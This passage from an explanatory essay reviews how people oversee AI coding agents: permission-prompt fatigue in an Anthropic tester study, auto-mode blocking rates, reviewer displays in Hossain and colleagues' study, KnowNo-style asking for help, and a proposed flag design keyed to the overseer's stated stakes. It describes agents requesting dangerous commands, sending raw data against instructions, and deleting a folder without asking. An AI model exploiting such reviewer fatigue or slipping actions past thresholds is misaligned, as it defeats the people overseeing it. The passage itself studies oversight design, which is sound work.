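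In a more informative, controlled test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If overseers responded to flags as these testers responded to prompts, a detector that flags 95% of dangerous actions would prevent only about 13% of them.

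Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People had refused six of the 116 it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were not protecting their own files. The test covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how many harmless ones auto mode would block. Still, the decline over a session is large and is what one would expect from habit.

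People are more attentive to some requests than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Plans differ from commands in many ways, and a user may reject a plan because she dislikes the design. But plans also arrive less often and describe what the agent is trying to achieve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the most common type of prompt in working products, a raw command on a single line, also gives the user the least information.

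Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much extra information helps people review an agent's requests. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

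| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information went with fewer unsafe approvals and slower decisions. The difference between the last two displays is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the stated consequence, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, the two displays did equally badly, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

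Half the requests in this study were unsafe, which probably kept people alert. If the same rates held when only one request in 1,000 was dangerous, people shown the stated consequence instead of the short description would stop about 0.3 more dangerous requests per 1,000 and refuse about 58 more harmless ones. For the change to be worthwhile, missing a danger would have to be roughly 190 times as bad as a needless refusal, before counting nearly five extra hours of reading. The estimate is rough because approvals of harmless requests fell by only seven out of 120.

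### Agents that ask when several actions seem possible

An agent can also save people's attention by asking only when it is unsure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) describes KnowNo, the best-known early method. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and estimates the probability that each is right. The robot keeps the steps whose probability reaches a cutoff. It acts if only one step remains and asks the person to choose if several do.

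The designer sets the cutoff using past requests for which people have marked the right step. With 100 such requests and a target of 95%, the right step must reach the cutoff in 96 of them, one extra to allow for the small sample. As long as new requests resemble the old ones, the robot will keep the right step at least 95% of the time on average. The steps it keeps form a prediction set over actions instead of states.

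Later work aims to ask fewer questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) gives the model examples of earlier reasoning about ambiguous requests, so that it can tell real ambiguity from its own confusion. In *Explore until Confident* (2024), a robot answering a question about a building keeps exploring until its set contains a single answer. The damaged robots described earlier use similar calibration but fall back on a safe default instead of asking anyone.

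KnowNo's rule has the same weakness as the prediction sets over states, because its cutoff does not depend on L. With a cutoff of 0.10, an agent that assigns a probability of 0.98 to deleting the folder and 0.02 to keeping it would delete it without asking, even at L = 1,000. CASEL is better suited to tail risk because it also weighs the severity of an error before deciding whether to seek approval.

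The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. A choice between two bowls may be safer in this respect than a request for permission, because nobody can answer it by clicking "approve". *Options, Not Clicks* offers some indirect support. Its system, ConLeash, lets users choose how far a permission extends, and they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with it as with ordinary prompts. That shows people will use better options when they have them, but the study had only 16 participants, too few to settle how carefully people choose.

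### Flags that open onto the numbers

The main argument for flags is that people can take them in at a glance, and the alarm experiments suggest that people will act on them reliably if most flags are real. A company can also require its staff to stop whenever a flag appears, and can check afterwards whether they did. If staff see "2% chance of live data" instead, someone who went ahead can say that 2% seemed low, and LeClerc's results with students show that many people would sincerely think so.

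However, students largely ignored a recommendation that came without reasons, and reviewers who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. A flag also can't help an overseer whose stakes differ from those the designer assumed.

A mixed design uses flags and probabilities where each works best. The overseer states her L in advance, and the agent derives the cutoff from it. Most actions go ahead without a prompt, and the agent logs its estimates for them. When an action crosses the cutoff, the overseer sees a flag with a recommendation, followed by the figures that produced it. For the folder at L = 1,000, the flag might read: "Ask the owner first. 2% chance of live data, which is 100 times your limit. No working backup." The flag compares the risk with her limit because very few of LeClerc's students worked out a cutoff for themselves. It mentions the backup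 because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable and give stronger warnings when it isn't.

Showing the detailed display only for flagged deletions saves most of the reading time. At 33 seconds each, reading about all 100,000 deletions would take over 900 hours, while reading about the 5,090 with flags would take 47. Flagging first also improves the trade-off in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Among flagged requests, 1.9% of which are dangerous, the detailed display is justified if a missed danger is at least about ten times as bad as a needless refusal, compared with 190 times without the detector. Two levels of flag could reduce the reading further, although people may treat the lower level as no flag.

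Fatigue is also a reason to send different messages to people and programs. A program can compare 100,000 probabilities with 100,000 cutoffs without becoming less accurate along the way. The agent can therefore send its full estimates to a checking program, which selects the ones a person should see. This delays the conversion to flags until the program has both the estimate and the overseer's stakes. If the backups fail, she can change L once and the program can recalculate every flag.

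The evidence for this design is indirect. None of the displays that Hossain and colleagues compared included a probability, and LeClerc's students were salting roads, where the danger came up every few days. A realistic test would have to place one dangerous action among hundreds of harmless ones and vary what the reviewer sees when that action comes up for review.
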